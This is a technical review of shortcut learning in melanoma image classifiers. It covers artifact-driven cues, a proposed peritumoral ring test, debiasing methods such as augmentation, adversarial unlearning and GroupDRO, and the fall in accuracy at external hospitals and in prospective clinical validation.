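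A camera trace may cover the whole picture and look the same around every suspicious lesion from one clinic, but it should stop predicting melanoma at a hospital that uses its cameras differently. Sun damage can predict melanoma in many hospitals, but it covers the whole cheek or forearm, so it doesn't fade over a few millimetres. If the mask reveals the lesion's size, size can also predict melanoma at other hospitals, but a large harmless mole would then get the same high score as a large melanoma.

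Each of these tests can mislead when used alone. Specks of pigment that the mask missed and ink drawn close to the lesion both produce a cue that fades very quickly with distance from the lesion. A real field of altered cells could be so wide that its cue hardly fades before the edge of the photograph.

The external test can be wrong in both directions. Bissoto and colleagues pointed out that their two collections might share the same bias, in which case a shortcut learned from one would still work on the other. A real sign can also fail the test if the network learned it in a form that depends on the original camera. When Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray networks on another collection, those trained with the lungs hidden had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.63. Those trained on the lungs alone, which contain much of the legitimate evidence, did little better, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.67. All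 the networks were tested on whole X-rays, and this difference from their training images may have lowered the scores further.

### Building the test

The first step is to check that the masks are the same for melanomas and benign lesions, because a network can use a difference between them to identify the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues demonstrated this with eye photographs by enlarging the masks for only one of two diagnoses. Even the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for a network trained on the optic disc alone.

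The next step is to divide the skin around the lesion into rings at fixed distances, in millimetres, from its border. The curve of a complete ring would reveal the lesion's size, so it is better to give the network only small square patches, the same number from each ring. Patches around a large lesion still lie closer to the edge of the photograph, where the lens often darkens the picture, so the melanomas and benign lesions should also be similar in size. The rings should start about a millimetre outside the border, to allow for disagreement about where it lies and for image compression, which can smear the lesion's colour into the adjoining skin.

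Rings also need more skin than most dermoscopic photographs show, so researchers would have to take a wider picture or several overlapping ones.

Researchers should then match each melanoma with a benign lesion photographed with the same device, on the same part of the body, in a patient of similar age and with similar sun damage. The benign lesion should be one that a doctor removed on suspicion of melanoma, because it is more likely to have been prepared for the photograph in the same way, including with ink markings, a ruler and shaving.

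If a study includes only removed lesions, its benign group may have unusually sun-damaged skin. A doctor may remove a fairly ordinary mole because the patient's skin is badly sun-damaged, but will remove a striking melanoma whatever the skin looks like. A network could then learn to treat sun damage as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Matching the benign and melanoma groups on sun damage prevents this, but researchers should grade the damage several centimetres from the lesion. If they graded it right beside the tumour, they might mistake a reaction to the tumour for sun damage, and the matching would then remove the sign they were looking for.

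Each patient should also supply comparison skin, photographed in the same session on the same part of the body but well away from any lesion. The useful quantity is

D = s(skin beside the lesion) − s(comparison skin)

where s is the network's melanoma score. Sun damage and the colour cast of the camera raise or lower both scores, so they largely cancel. Anything that happened only beside the lesion remains in D, whether it is spreading tumour or redness from a razor. The AUC of D for melanomas against the matched benign lesions then shows whether the skin beside melanomas differs in a way that ordinary treatment of a suspicious lesion doesn't explain.

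If a difference remains, the researchers should test the same network, without retraining it, on pictures from a hospital that uses different equipment. If the network fails there, the cue could still be a real sign, but nobody should rely on it yet.

The last step is registration, which means aligning the photograph with a map of what the pathologist found. The photograph has to be taken before the surgeon marks the skin, and the removed tissue needs a stitch or notch to show the laboratory how it was oriented on the body. Matching the photograph to the map is difficult because skin shrinks and bends after removal. Layer-by-layer surgery would provide the best maps because the whole edge of the tissue is checked.

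Registration allows the most convincing comparison, which is between two patches of skin at the same distance from the border of one melanoma, with tumour cells under only one of them. Researchers can find such pairs because melanomas often spread further on one side than on the other. The patient, camera, lesion size and general sun damage are the same for both patches, so if the patch with tumour cells consistently scores higher, those factors can't explain the difference. The pathologist should also record inflammation and widened vessels, since the visible sign could be a reaction that extends beyond the tumour cells. Detecting a field of genetically altered cells that look normal would require DNA probes.

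### An example with invented numbers

The AUCs in this table and the distances at which the tumour signal fades are invented. The AUCs show what patches from each ring might give if only one cue were present. Only the last column shows AUCs after matching.

| Only cue present | 1–2 mm | 3–4 mm | 5–6 mm | 9–10 mm | Elsewhere on the patient | 1–2 mm, new hospital | 1–2 mm, lesions of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
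| Tumour-related change | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Camera trace | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Sun damage | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lesion size | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Pigment the mask missed | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

In the ring of skin nearest the lesion, all five cues give an AUC between 0.58 and 0.66, so the AUC there can't show which cue is responsible. But the camera trace disappears at the new hospital, and sun damage is just as informative in skin elsewhere on the patient. The size cue disappears when the lesions are the same size. It also gets slightly stronger farther from the lesion, because the outer patches around large lesions are closer to the dark edge of the picture.

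Missed pigment is harder to rule out because it differs from the tumour signal only at 3 to 6 mm. If the tumour cells reached no further than 2 mm, the two rows would be the same, and only a microscope could tell the two explanations apart. Real pictures would also contain several cues at once, so their numbers would be a mixture of these rows.

The study must be large enough to tell the rows apart. A standard approximation for the standard error of an AUC of A, with m melanomas and n controls, is

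SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (m × n)

With an AUC of 0.60, 200 melanomas and 200 controls, the variance is (0.24 + 13.6 + 17.9) / 40,000 = 0.0008, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.028. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.545 to 0.655. A study of this size would therefore be enough to show that the AUC is above chance, but not to distinguish 0.60 from 0.64. Cutting ten patches from each lesion's image would not narrow the interval much, because patches from the same patient are not independent.

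A fall in AUC from one ring to the next is harder to establish. The rings come from the same lesions, so their AUCs tend to be too high or too low together. If the correlation between two rings' AUCs is 0.5, the difference between them also has a standard error of about 0.028. The fall from 0.66 to 0.51 in the first row would be easy to detect. The fall from 0.60 to 0.55 would have a confidence interval from just below zero to about 0.11, and a study would need roughly 500 melanomas and 500 controls for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

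The comparison within a single melanoma needs even more patients. In the Mohs series, 20 of 52 melanomas had margins that differed by at least 5 mm. At that rate, 200 melanomas would include about 77 with clearly uneven spread. If the patch with tumour cells scored higher in 60 percent of those, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 49 to 71 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

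### How close existing studies come

Nobody seems to have published a ring test of this kind on dermoscopic photographs. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design, using microscope slides of breast tissue on which experts had outlined normal, benign, atypical and cancerous regions. The study compared the inside of each region with two rings around it and with tissue more than 2 mm from any outlined lesion, taking the same number of image windows from each zone. The table gives two of the study's nine comparisons. Atypical ductal hyperplasia is an abnormal growth in the milk ducts, and ductal carcinoma in situ is a cancer still confined to the ducts.

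| AUC for telling apart | Inside | 0–0.5 mm | 0.5–1 mm | More than 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical from benign or normal regions | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Atypical ductal hyperplasia from ductal carcinoma in situ | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the AUC falls with distance, as expected for a local sign. It was 0.22 higher for the nearest ring than for distant tissue (confidence interval 0.15 to 0.30). In the second row, the nearest ring has an AUC of 0.65, but distant tissue did just as well. The network may therefore have been using something common to the whole slide, such as the patient's age or the staining, rather than a sign of cancer in the neighbouring tissue.

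Even the result in the first row doesn't prove that the tissue around a lesion changes. The experts had not outlined every lesion on the slides, so some rings probably contained unmarked pieces of lesion, just as a badly drawn mask can leave pigment outside it. Hernandez and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because it used only one network and didn't correct for making nine comparisons.

A mammography study, *Evaluation of the peritumoral features using radiomics and deep learning technology*, also varied the distance. A network that saw only the tissue around a breast mass had an AUC of 0.805 at 1 mm, 0.861 at 2 mm and 0.847 at 5 mm, compared with 0.838 for the mass itself. The AUC didn't fall steadily with distance, but if each band started at the edge of the mass, we wouldn't expect it to, because the wider bands contained the narrower ones. The shape of a band can also reveal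 the size and outline of the mass inside it.

Skin researchers have also varied the border by leaving the lesion visible and adding skin around it. Burdick, Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Skin Lesion Segmentation in a Convolutional Classifier*, found that enlarging the border improved classification up to a point. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020), accuracy stayed between 81 and 82.7 percent however far the mask extended. Neither result shows what information the skin contains, because the lesion was still in the image and a wider mask also restores parts of the lesion that a tight one cuts off. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) replaced the whole background with white, which removes near and distant skin together.

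Some of the necessary data already exists. Total-body photography captures the rest of a patient's skin in the same session, though in less detail than a dermatoscope. Surgeons who remove melanomas layer by layer map where the tumour ends. A hospital that does both could start by photographing a wide area around each suspicious lesion before anyone marks or cuts the skin.

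## Reducing a model's dependence on the background

Nobody has run that study yet, so developers have to decide how to treat the background without knowing whether the skin around the lesion holds a sign of melanoma. Most remedies risk lowering a network's score on familiar images, because the network loses the advantage the shortcut gave it. A remedy can also lower the score by destroying useful information, so a lower score is neither a reason to reject the remedy nor proof that it worked.

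### Better images

The most direct remedy is an image collection in which artifacts are equally common beside melanomas and beside benign lesions. Winkler and colleagues suggested that dermatologists avoid marking the skin, but Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Skin Deep Unlearning*, consider it unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits. They recommend that clinics at least record which instrument took each picture.

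Balancing an existing collection is also difficult. Seven artifacts, each present or absent, can occur in 2⁷ = 128 combinations, or 256 groups when the images are also divided by diagnosis. *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (Bissoto, Barata and colleagues, 2022) notes that some of these groups may contain few images or none. Someone also has to find the artifacts. For *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026), Wegley, Hoog and colleagues marked ink and dark corners in the ISIC 2019 images by hand and corrected a program's outlines of hairs and rulers.

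Discarding images until the groups are equal can also reduce accuracy on some images. Attia and Mukherjee cut the 6,224 non-melanoma images in their training set to 774, to match the number of melanomas. Accuracy on a balanced test set from HAM10000 rose from 74.3 to 84.8 percent. But on 100 ISIC images of patients with darker skin, the network trained on the smaller set classified 64 percent correctly, while the one trained on the full set classified 82 percent correctly. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the larger set happened to cover a wider range of images.

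Developers can instead add artificial images of the rarer diagnosis, usually made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN copies artifacts as well as lesions. In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022), Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros found dark frames in 251 of 1,000 real malignant images and 57 of 1,000 real benign ones. When they trained a separate GAN for each diagnosis, frames appeared in 381 of 1,000 artificial malignant images and 78 of 1,000 artificial benign ones. The frames were large and dark on the artificial malignant images but barely visible on the benign ones.

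Even so, adding 15,000 malignant images from such a GAN made a classifier less sensitive to frames. Pasting a frame onto the 7,530 test images changed 59 predictions on average, down from 129. When the added images came from a GAN trained on both diagnoses together, the frame changed 223. Artificial images don't always help, so a developer has to repeat the insertion test after adding them.

### Cropping and segmentation

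Cropping an image to the lesion, or blacking out everything else, removes background artifacts, including those that nobody has labelled. It also removes the context that the surrounding skin provides, and the result depends heavily on where the border is drawn.

Removing the background can also worsen a model's performance on unfamiliar images. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues reported that when they replaced the background with the average of all training images and left the lesion visible, the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas. If the background had contained only shortcuts peculiar to ISIC, removing it should not have lowered the AUC on the Atlas. The background may contain information that is valid in both collections, or the automatic outlines used for the Atlas may have cut off parts of the lesions.

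Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei add that segmentation cannot remove a hair or a ruler that lies across the lesion, and that safely cropping out ink takes an experienced dermatologist.

### Changing the background during training

Augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images. If the copies differ only in the background and keep the same diagnosis, the network learns to rely less on the background.

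Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues added frames or rulers to training images at random, regardless of diagnosis. The arithmetic shows why this works. In their labelled images, 26 percent of the malignant pictures and 5 percent of the benign ones had frames, so a frame multiplied the odds of malignancy by about 5. If every training image has a 50 percent chance of receiving a frame, the shares become

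malignant: 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63

benign: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

and a frame now multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A missing frame is as informative as before, since it still multiplies the odds by 0.78, but only half as many pictures lack one. Adding a frame to every image would remove the cue completely, but the network would then never train on a picture without a frame.

The table shows the results with a 50 percent chance of insertion. F1 is for ordinary test pictures.

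| Network and artifact | Predictions changed by the artifact, before | After | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| EfficientNet-B2, frame | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0.866 | 0.791 |
| Vision transformer, frame | 66.6% | 2.1% | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| DenseNet121, ruler | 1.9% | 1.2% | 0.896 | 0.889 |
| EfficientNet-B2, ruler | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.879 | 0.890 |
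| Vision transformer, ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.889 | 0.803 |

The method nearly eliminated two of the networks' sensitivity to frames without lowering their F1 on ordinary pictures. In two other cases, F1 on ordinary pictures fell by eight or nine points. DenseNet has two different F1 scores before any insertion, 0.882 and 0.896, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance.

Insertion works only for artifacts that a developer has thought of. CAMEO, Attia and Mukherjee's method, replaces the whole background instead. It starts with an EfficientNet-B4 trained in the ordinary way on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions from HAM10000, and then takes four steps:

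1. It draws two heat maps of what this network uses in each picture. One comes from Grad-CAM++ and the other from Integrated Gradients, which tracks how the score changes as the picture fades in from a blank one. It also adds noise too faint to see and checks whether the heat moves. In about a quarter of the pictures, it moved enough for the program to flag them as unstable.
2. It erases the heat in the top right corner, where HAM10000 pictures often have a ruler, averages the two maps and turns the hottest area into a mask of the lesion.
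3. It keeps everything under the mask and paints textured artificial skin around it, in one of six tones from very light to very dark. A stable picture gets one such copy and an unstable picture gets two, with a wider choice of tones.
4. It trains a new network on the originals and the copies together.

Attia and Mukherjee then tested the networks on 342 pictures, once with the original backgrounds and once with artificial ones.

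| Training | Accuracy, original backgrounds | Accuracy, replaced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (average of five runs) | 82.7% | 74.5% |
| CAMEO (average of five runs) | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Random backgrounds that don't imitate skin tones (one run) | 83.0% | 81.6% |
| Gradient reversal, explained below (one run) | 83.3% | 73.4% |
| Earlier version with a flat colour as background | 78.7% | 56.4% |

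CAMEO reduced the drop in performance on new backgrounds from 8.2 to 2.1 points without lowering accuracy on the original images. In another test, Attia and Mukherjee gave 150 lesions six different backgrounds each. The ordinary network changed its answer in 19.8 percent of cases, and the CAMEO network in 5.4 percent. Random backgrounds worked as well as realistic skin tones, and Attia and Mukherjee accept that the method doesn't depend on the tones. They think the flat colour failed because the network learned it as a new shortcut.

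These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test pictures were made by the same cutting and painting as the training copies. The three methods trained on copies with textured or random backgrounds, including one not in the table, scored between 79.8 and 81.6 percent. Gradient reversal, which was not trained on such copies, did no better than ordinary training. Some of CAMEO's gain could therefore come from familiarity with pasted lesions.

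On the 100 real pictures of patients with darker skin, CAMEO got 66 percent right, compared with 64 percent for ordinary training on the same balanced set. On the 63 of those pictures most like the training data, its AUC was lower, at 0.676 compared with 0.796.

The masks are also inaccurate. On average, their overlap with hand-drawn outlines is only 42 percent of the total area that either covers, compared with 55 percent for a simple rule that marks the darkest part of the picture. The painted copies must therefore often lose part of the lesion or keep some of the original skin.

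### Penalising the wrong explanation

Developers can also leave the images alone and change what the network gets penalised for. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a second term to the loss:

total loss = diagnosis error + λ × explanation error

The number λ sets the weight of the explanation error. To compute this error, contextual decomposition tracks the influence of a chosen group of pixels, such as a colour patch, through the network. At every layer, it splits the values into a part from the chosen pixels and a part from everything else. The patch should contribute nothing, so the penalty grows as its contribution moves further from zero.

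They trained VGG16 on ISIC images and used a program to find the patches by their colour. The AUCs are averages of three runs:

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Penalty on the patches' contribution | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Penalty on gradients, an older method | 0.75 | 0.86 |

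The penalty helped a little, but only one point more than leaving out the images with patches. The older method may have done badly partly because it needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train it with small batches and a low learning rate.

Neither column shows whether the penalty stopped the network from missing melanomas with a patch beside them, which is the dangerous error, because the test images contained no such melanomas. Nauta and colleagues created them by pasting patches into melanoma images. Running the same test on the penalised network would be far more informative than a change of one or two points in AUC.

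A penalty also has to target a specific part of the image, so it can cover a patch or a ruler but can't isolate a camera's colour cast, which affects the whole picture, including the lesion. The developer has to be right about what the network should ignore. Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong explanations produce a wrong model. If redness beside a tumour were a real sign, a penalty on all the surrounding skin would train the network to ignore it.

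### Unlearning an artifact

Adversarial unlearning requires labelling which pictures contain an artifact, but not marking where it is. In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues used the first two of a ResNet-18's four blocks of layers as a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a set of numbers. The remaining two blocks used these features to predict the diagnosis. The researchers also attached seven small detectors to the same features, one for each type of artifact they had labelled by hand.

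For the first 100 passes through the training data, they trained only the extractor and the diagnosis part. In the next 100 passes, the detectors learned to recognise rulers, ink and the other artifacts from the features. Normally, the extractor would also adjust to make their job easier. Bissoto and colleagues multiplied the detectors' correction by −0.3 before it reached the extractor, so the extractor changed in the opposite direction:

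change in extractor = −η × (gradient of diagnosis error − 0.3 × gradient of artifact error)

Here η is the size of the step, and a gradient is the direction in which an error grows fastest. Training therefore keeps making the extractor's features more useful for diagnosis and less useful for detecting a ruler. If this works, even a detector that is still being trained does no better than chance.

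Reversal has a weakness. It rewards the extractor for making a detector wrong, but a detector that is always wrong still reveals the ruler, since anyone could reverse its answers. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried a confusion loss, which rewards uncertainty. If p is the probability that the detector gives to "ruler", the loss is

−½ × [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5, and rises to 2.3 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Training alternates between the detector and the extractor, because the detector is trained to find the artifact and the extractor to hide it.

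To test both methods, they exaggerated the bias in ISIC images. They deleted the benign training pictures with ink and added 20 altered copies of each malignant one, and they treated rulers in a similar way. The test pictures were the 130 lesions of Winkler and colleagues, with rulers added digitally. These are average AUCs over six runs:

| Training | Ink in the test pictures | Rulers in the test pictures |
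|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| Gradient reversal | 0.957 | 0.874 |
| Confusion loss | 0.917 | 0.938 |
| Both | 0.949 | 0.958 |

Every version scored at least 0.99 on the clean pictures. The best version for each artifact removed more than half of the harm from ink and about three quarters of the harm from rulers. But gradient reversal was the best method for ink and the worst for rulers, so a developer would have to try several methods.

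They also tried to reduce the networks' dependence on the camera, using the image's dimensions in pixels as a stand-in for which camera took it. With ResNeXt-101, the confusion loss raised the AUC from 0.768 to 0.857 on ordinary photographs from the Asan collection. On dermoscopic images from the Atlas, it improved only two of the five network designs they tested. They focused on ResNeXt-101 because it scored highest on these same test sets, which makes its results look somewhat better than they would on new images.

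Unlearning can remove useful information along with the shortcut. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers often appear beside large or irregular lesions. A feature extractor trained to remove all information about rulers may also discard information about the lesion's size or irregularity.

### Separating disease from artifact without labels

Some newer methods try to avoid having to label artifacts. In *Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume that each picture has two independent causes, the disease and the circumstances of the photograph. Their network, CausalProto, has a separate encoder for each cause. A penalty grows when one encoder's output helps predict the other's, which pushes the encoders to record different things.

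Each encoder has its own library of prototypes, or typical examples. The disease prototypes correspond to real training images, so a doctor can look up the cases that a new lesion resembles. The other library holds 50 typical circumstances. To diagnose a lesion, CausalProto combines its disease features with each of the 50 in turn and averages the answers:

P(diagnosis) = (1/50) × Σ P(diagnosis | disease features, circumstance m)

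The averaging is meant to give the prediction the network would make if the lesion were equally likely to appear in any of these circumstances.

CausalProto had a balanced accuracy of 80.5 percent on HAM10000, compared with 73.5 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ISIC 2019, CausalProto scored 75 percent and the ResNet-50 scored 68 percent. Without the averaging step, CausalProto's scores fell to 77 percent on HAM10000 and 71 percent on ISIC 2019.

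These are large gains, but they don't show that the network ignores artifacts. Jia and colleagues trained and tested within each collection, where a shortcut learned in training still helps in testing. Making the two encoders independent also doesn't determine which of them records the ruler. If rulers predict melanoma, the disease encoder reduces the diagnosis error by detecting them. The paper's "purity" score for prototypes has the same problem. It measures whether a prototype belongs consistently to one diagnosis, so a prototype of a ruler that appeared only beside melanomas would get a perfect score.

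### Trap sets

A trap set can reveal whether a classifier relies on artifacts such as rulers. Researchers divide a collection so that artifacts appear more often with one diagnosis in the training images and with the opposite diagnosis in the test images. For example, rulers might appear beside 60 percent of melanomas and 20 percent of moles in the training images, with the percentages swapped in the test images. A program that scores images only by whether a ruler is present would then have an AUC of 0.70 on the training images and 0.30 on the test images. A network that has learned to use only the lesion should do about equally well on both.

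Bissoto and colleagues used a trap set in 2020 to compare three versions of ResNet-18, and also tested them on the Atlas:

| Version | AUC on the trap test | AUC on the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Gradient reversal for seven artifacts | 0.514 | 0.760 |
| Averaged background | 0.624 | 0.705 |

The unchanged network did worse than chance on the trap test, so it must have relied on the artifacts. Averaging the background gave the best result on the trap test but the worst on the Atlas. Gradient reversal did best on the Atlas, but was barely above chance on the trap test.

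The two tests measure different things. In the trap test, any remaining reliance on an artifact pushes the network toward the wrong answer. Averaging the background removes most artifacts from the test pictures, so there is much less to mislead the network, even if it learned to rely on them. Gradient reversal leaves the artifacts in the pictures, so a network that has only partly unlearned them is still misled.

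The Atlas was not arranged to penalize reliance on artifacts, so partly reducing their influence may be enough there. With a partial reduction, the network still has the surrounding skin and the true edge of the lesion, while the averaged version has lost the skin and depends on automatic outlines. The averaged version scored 1.7 points below the unchanged network on the Atlas, but this gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so it doesn't establish that averaging did harm. With a larger network, Inception-v4, averaging raised the trap result only from 0.526 to 0.558 and lowered the Atlas result from 0.785 to 0.724.

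Bissoto and colleagues concluded that the existing methods were not ready. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei objected that the experiment used all seven detectors at once, so one or two bad ones could have undermined the others.

Results on trap sets have improved since. In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues built trap sets of adjustable strength from about 20,000 images and tried a training method called GroupDRO. They sorted the training images into groups by diagnosis and combination of artifacts. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images, while GroupDRO minimises the error of the worst group:

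minimise the largest of (average error in group 1, average error in group 2, …)

If a network classifies moles without rulers almost perfectly but fails on moles with rulers, its average accuracy may still be high. GroupDRO forces it to improve on the group with rulers, where relying on the ruler causes errors.

They also altered the test pictures with a procedure called NoiseCrop, which replaces the background with random coloured dots and enlarges the lesion to fill the frame. It requires no retraining. On the strongest trap, the AUCs were:

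| Training | Test pictures unchanged | Test pictures after NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | just over 0.72 |
| GroupDRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

NoiseCrop alone produced most of the gain. The ordinary network must therefore have learned a good deal about lesions, even though its answers depended mostly on artifacts when they were visible. On weaker traps, where artifacts are still partly useful, both methods lowered the AUC, as expected. Colour patches remained more common on benign lesions in both the trap's training and test sets, so using them did not lower a network's score.

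The networks improved on images from other collections only where the artifacts resembled those in the training images. Bissoto and colleagues infer that the networks had learned to ignore the known artifacts but not to rely more on medically meaningful features.

### Removing the background or keeping it

That finding is the best argument for removing the background. Unlearning and GroupDRO address only labelled artifacts, and the labels may not cover them all. Removing the background also eliminates unlabelled artifacts outside the lesion, although a camera's colour cast and sharpness remain visible in the lesion itself.

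Keeping the background may preserve useful information. The background helps with actinic keratoses, and Bissoto and colleagues argued in 2020 that developers should look for ways to isolate the bias without discarding so much information. A network that receives the whole picture also doesn't depend on a lesion border, which even experts draw differently. Methods such as CAMEO keep the skin in the picture, but training on painted copies teaches the network to ignore it, which makes these methods closer to removal than they appear. The network would then ignore a real sign beside the tumour along with the shortcuts.

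For a classifier that only distinguishes melanomas from moles, removing most of the background seems the better choice at present. The harm from artifacts is well documented, and cropped images have often given results as good as whole ones. Keeping a margin of skin around the lesion protects against a border drawn too tightly. The developer can supply the patient's age and the body site as separate inputs, so that doctors can see them and check how much they affect the score. The case for keeping the surrounding skin is stronger if the classifier also has to recognise actinic keratoses. The developer can then insert artifacts at random during training to make them less informative.

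In either case, developers should keep the original photographs and train a second network on them. If it does better than the network trained on cropped photographs at several hospitals that supplied no training images, the background probably contains useful information, and the ring test could show whether that information comes from the tumour.

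## Judging whether a classifier is reliable in the clinic

A clinic that buys a classifier can rarely retrain it. The program comes with a fixed cut-off and some accuracy figures, which depend on the developers' cameras and patients and on how they marked lesions with pens and measured them with rulers. The figures may not hold elsewhere, so a buyer needs to know how much they can differ and why.

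### From the ISIC Archive to Modena

Bolelli and colleagues tested their networks on 25,849 dermoscopic images from the University Hospital of Modena in Italy, none of which they had used for training. Doctors there had taken the pictures between 2003 and 2019 with several devices. The cut-off came from a small set of ISIC images, at the point where sensitivity and specificity together were closest to perfect. These are the results for EfficientNet-B3, the better of the two networks:

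| | Held-out ISIC images | Modena |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| Sensitivity | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Specificity | 80.2% | 50.6% |

About 4,300 of the Modena images show melanomas. The network missed roughly 620 of them, compared with about 210 expected from the ISIC figures. It also flagged half of the other lesions. Some of those were other skin cancers, so not every false alarm would have been a wasted referral.

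Changing the cut-off would not have solved the problem in Modena. At the conventional cut-off of 0.5, specificity was 91 percent, but sensitivity was only 50 percent. Lesions were ranked much worse in Modena than on the Portuguese pictures that Maron and colleagues used, where the networks still ranked lesions quite well and mainly needed a different cut-off.

Bolelli and colleagues call the network's performance satisfactory because its AUC is higher than that of the 157 German dermatologists, but the dermatologists had judged different pictures. The paper also concludes that a hospital should adapt such a network to its own images before using it, which is a more useful finding.

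### Why shortcuts alone cannot explain the fall

Shortcuts could produce a fall like this. Only 7 percent of the Modena images contain a ruler, 1.9 percent contain ink, and none contain a colour patch. A network that had learned to treat patches as a sign of a benign lesion would lose that sign in Modena and flag more moles. But the lack of patches can't explain the missed melanomas, because in the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues examined, patches appeared only beside benign lesions.

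Bolelli and colleagues also retrained the network on altered images and tested it on Modena images altered in the same way. They wanted to know which features a network needs, but the results also help to explain the fall:

| What the network saw | AUC, ISIC | AUC, Modena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.967 | 0.798 | 0.169 |
| Image cropped so that the lesion fills 80 percent | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.162 |
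| Whole image in shades of grey | 0.956 | 0.767 | 0.189 |
| Only the lesion's outline | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.099 |

Cropping removes most of the skin, rulers and dark corners, yet the AUC fell almost as far with cropping as without it. For the other network, ResNet-152, it fell slightly further with cropping. Removing the colours did not help either, so a difference in colour cast is unlikely to be the main cause. The AUC fell ten points even for the network given only black-and-white outlines. Part of that loss may come from the program that drew the outlines, which was trained on ISIC images and may have drawn worse outlines on the Modena images.

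Despite these results, the network could still be using shortcuts that remain visible inside the lesion after cropping, such as the camera's sharpness. But shortcuts in the background probably explain only a small part of the fall.

The size cue, the share of the picture inside the lesion's outline, predicted melanoma almost as well in Modena (AUC 0.698) as on ISIC (0.722). Size may be a real sign of melanoma in both places, or photographers in both may frame large lesions in a similar way.

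A different selection of lesions can also lower the AUC. ADAE, the program that won the 2020 ISIC competition, had an AUC of 0.949 on all the competition's test images but 0.854 on those with a pathologist's diagnosis (Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*). Doctors tend to remove the benign lesions that worry them, so the benign lesions in the second group are probably harder to tell from melanoma. (Clinics may also use different cameras for lesions they remove and lesions they monitor, so a shortcut could account for part of the gap.) A hospital that tests a classifier only on removed lesions should therefore expect a lower AUC than the advertised one, even if nothing is wrong with the classifier.

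A clinic with more poor pictures would also get worse results from any classifier. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five network designs on ISIC images and selected 190 images that the networks consistently got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed these images and 80 that the networks had got right. Their agreement with the recorded diagnoses, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.08 for the images the networks got wrong and 0.61 for the others. Eighteen of the 270 images were too blurred or otherwise poor to diagnose easily, and some of the recorded diagnoses may be wrong.

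To find out how much shortcuts contributed in Modena, researchers would have to compare lesions of the same diagnosis and similar difficulty from both collections, then add and remove artifacts.

### Tests closer to practice

In PROVE-AI, Marchetti and colleagues tested ADAE on new patients at clinics in New York and New Jersey. Dermatologists had already decided to biopsy 603 lesions from 435 people, and 95 of the lesions were melanomas. The study used the cut-off at which ADAE had detected 95 percent of melanomas in the competition's test images. ADAE detected 96.8 percent of the melanomas in the new patients and ruled out melanoma in 37.4 percent of the other lesions.

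The sensitivity was thus very close to the value expected from the cut-off. However, some of the competition's test images came from the same New York hospital, so this was not a fully external test. ADAE had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.758 for the lesion's diameter alone. A buyer should ask for this kind of comparison, because a classifier is not worth paying for if it does no better than measuring the lesion's diameter.

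The dermatologists biopsied every lesion, but they also said what they would have done after seeing ADAE's score. They would have skipped the biopsy for 171 of the 508 lesions that were not melanoma and for four of the 95 melanomas. All four were invasive, and ADAE had flagged three of them. This works out to about 43 avoided biopsies for each melanoma left in place, at least at first, since the doctors would have monitored or tested some of these lesions in other ways.

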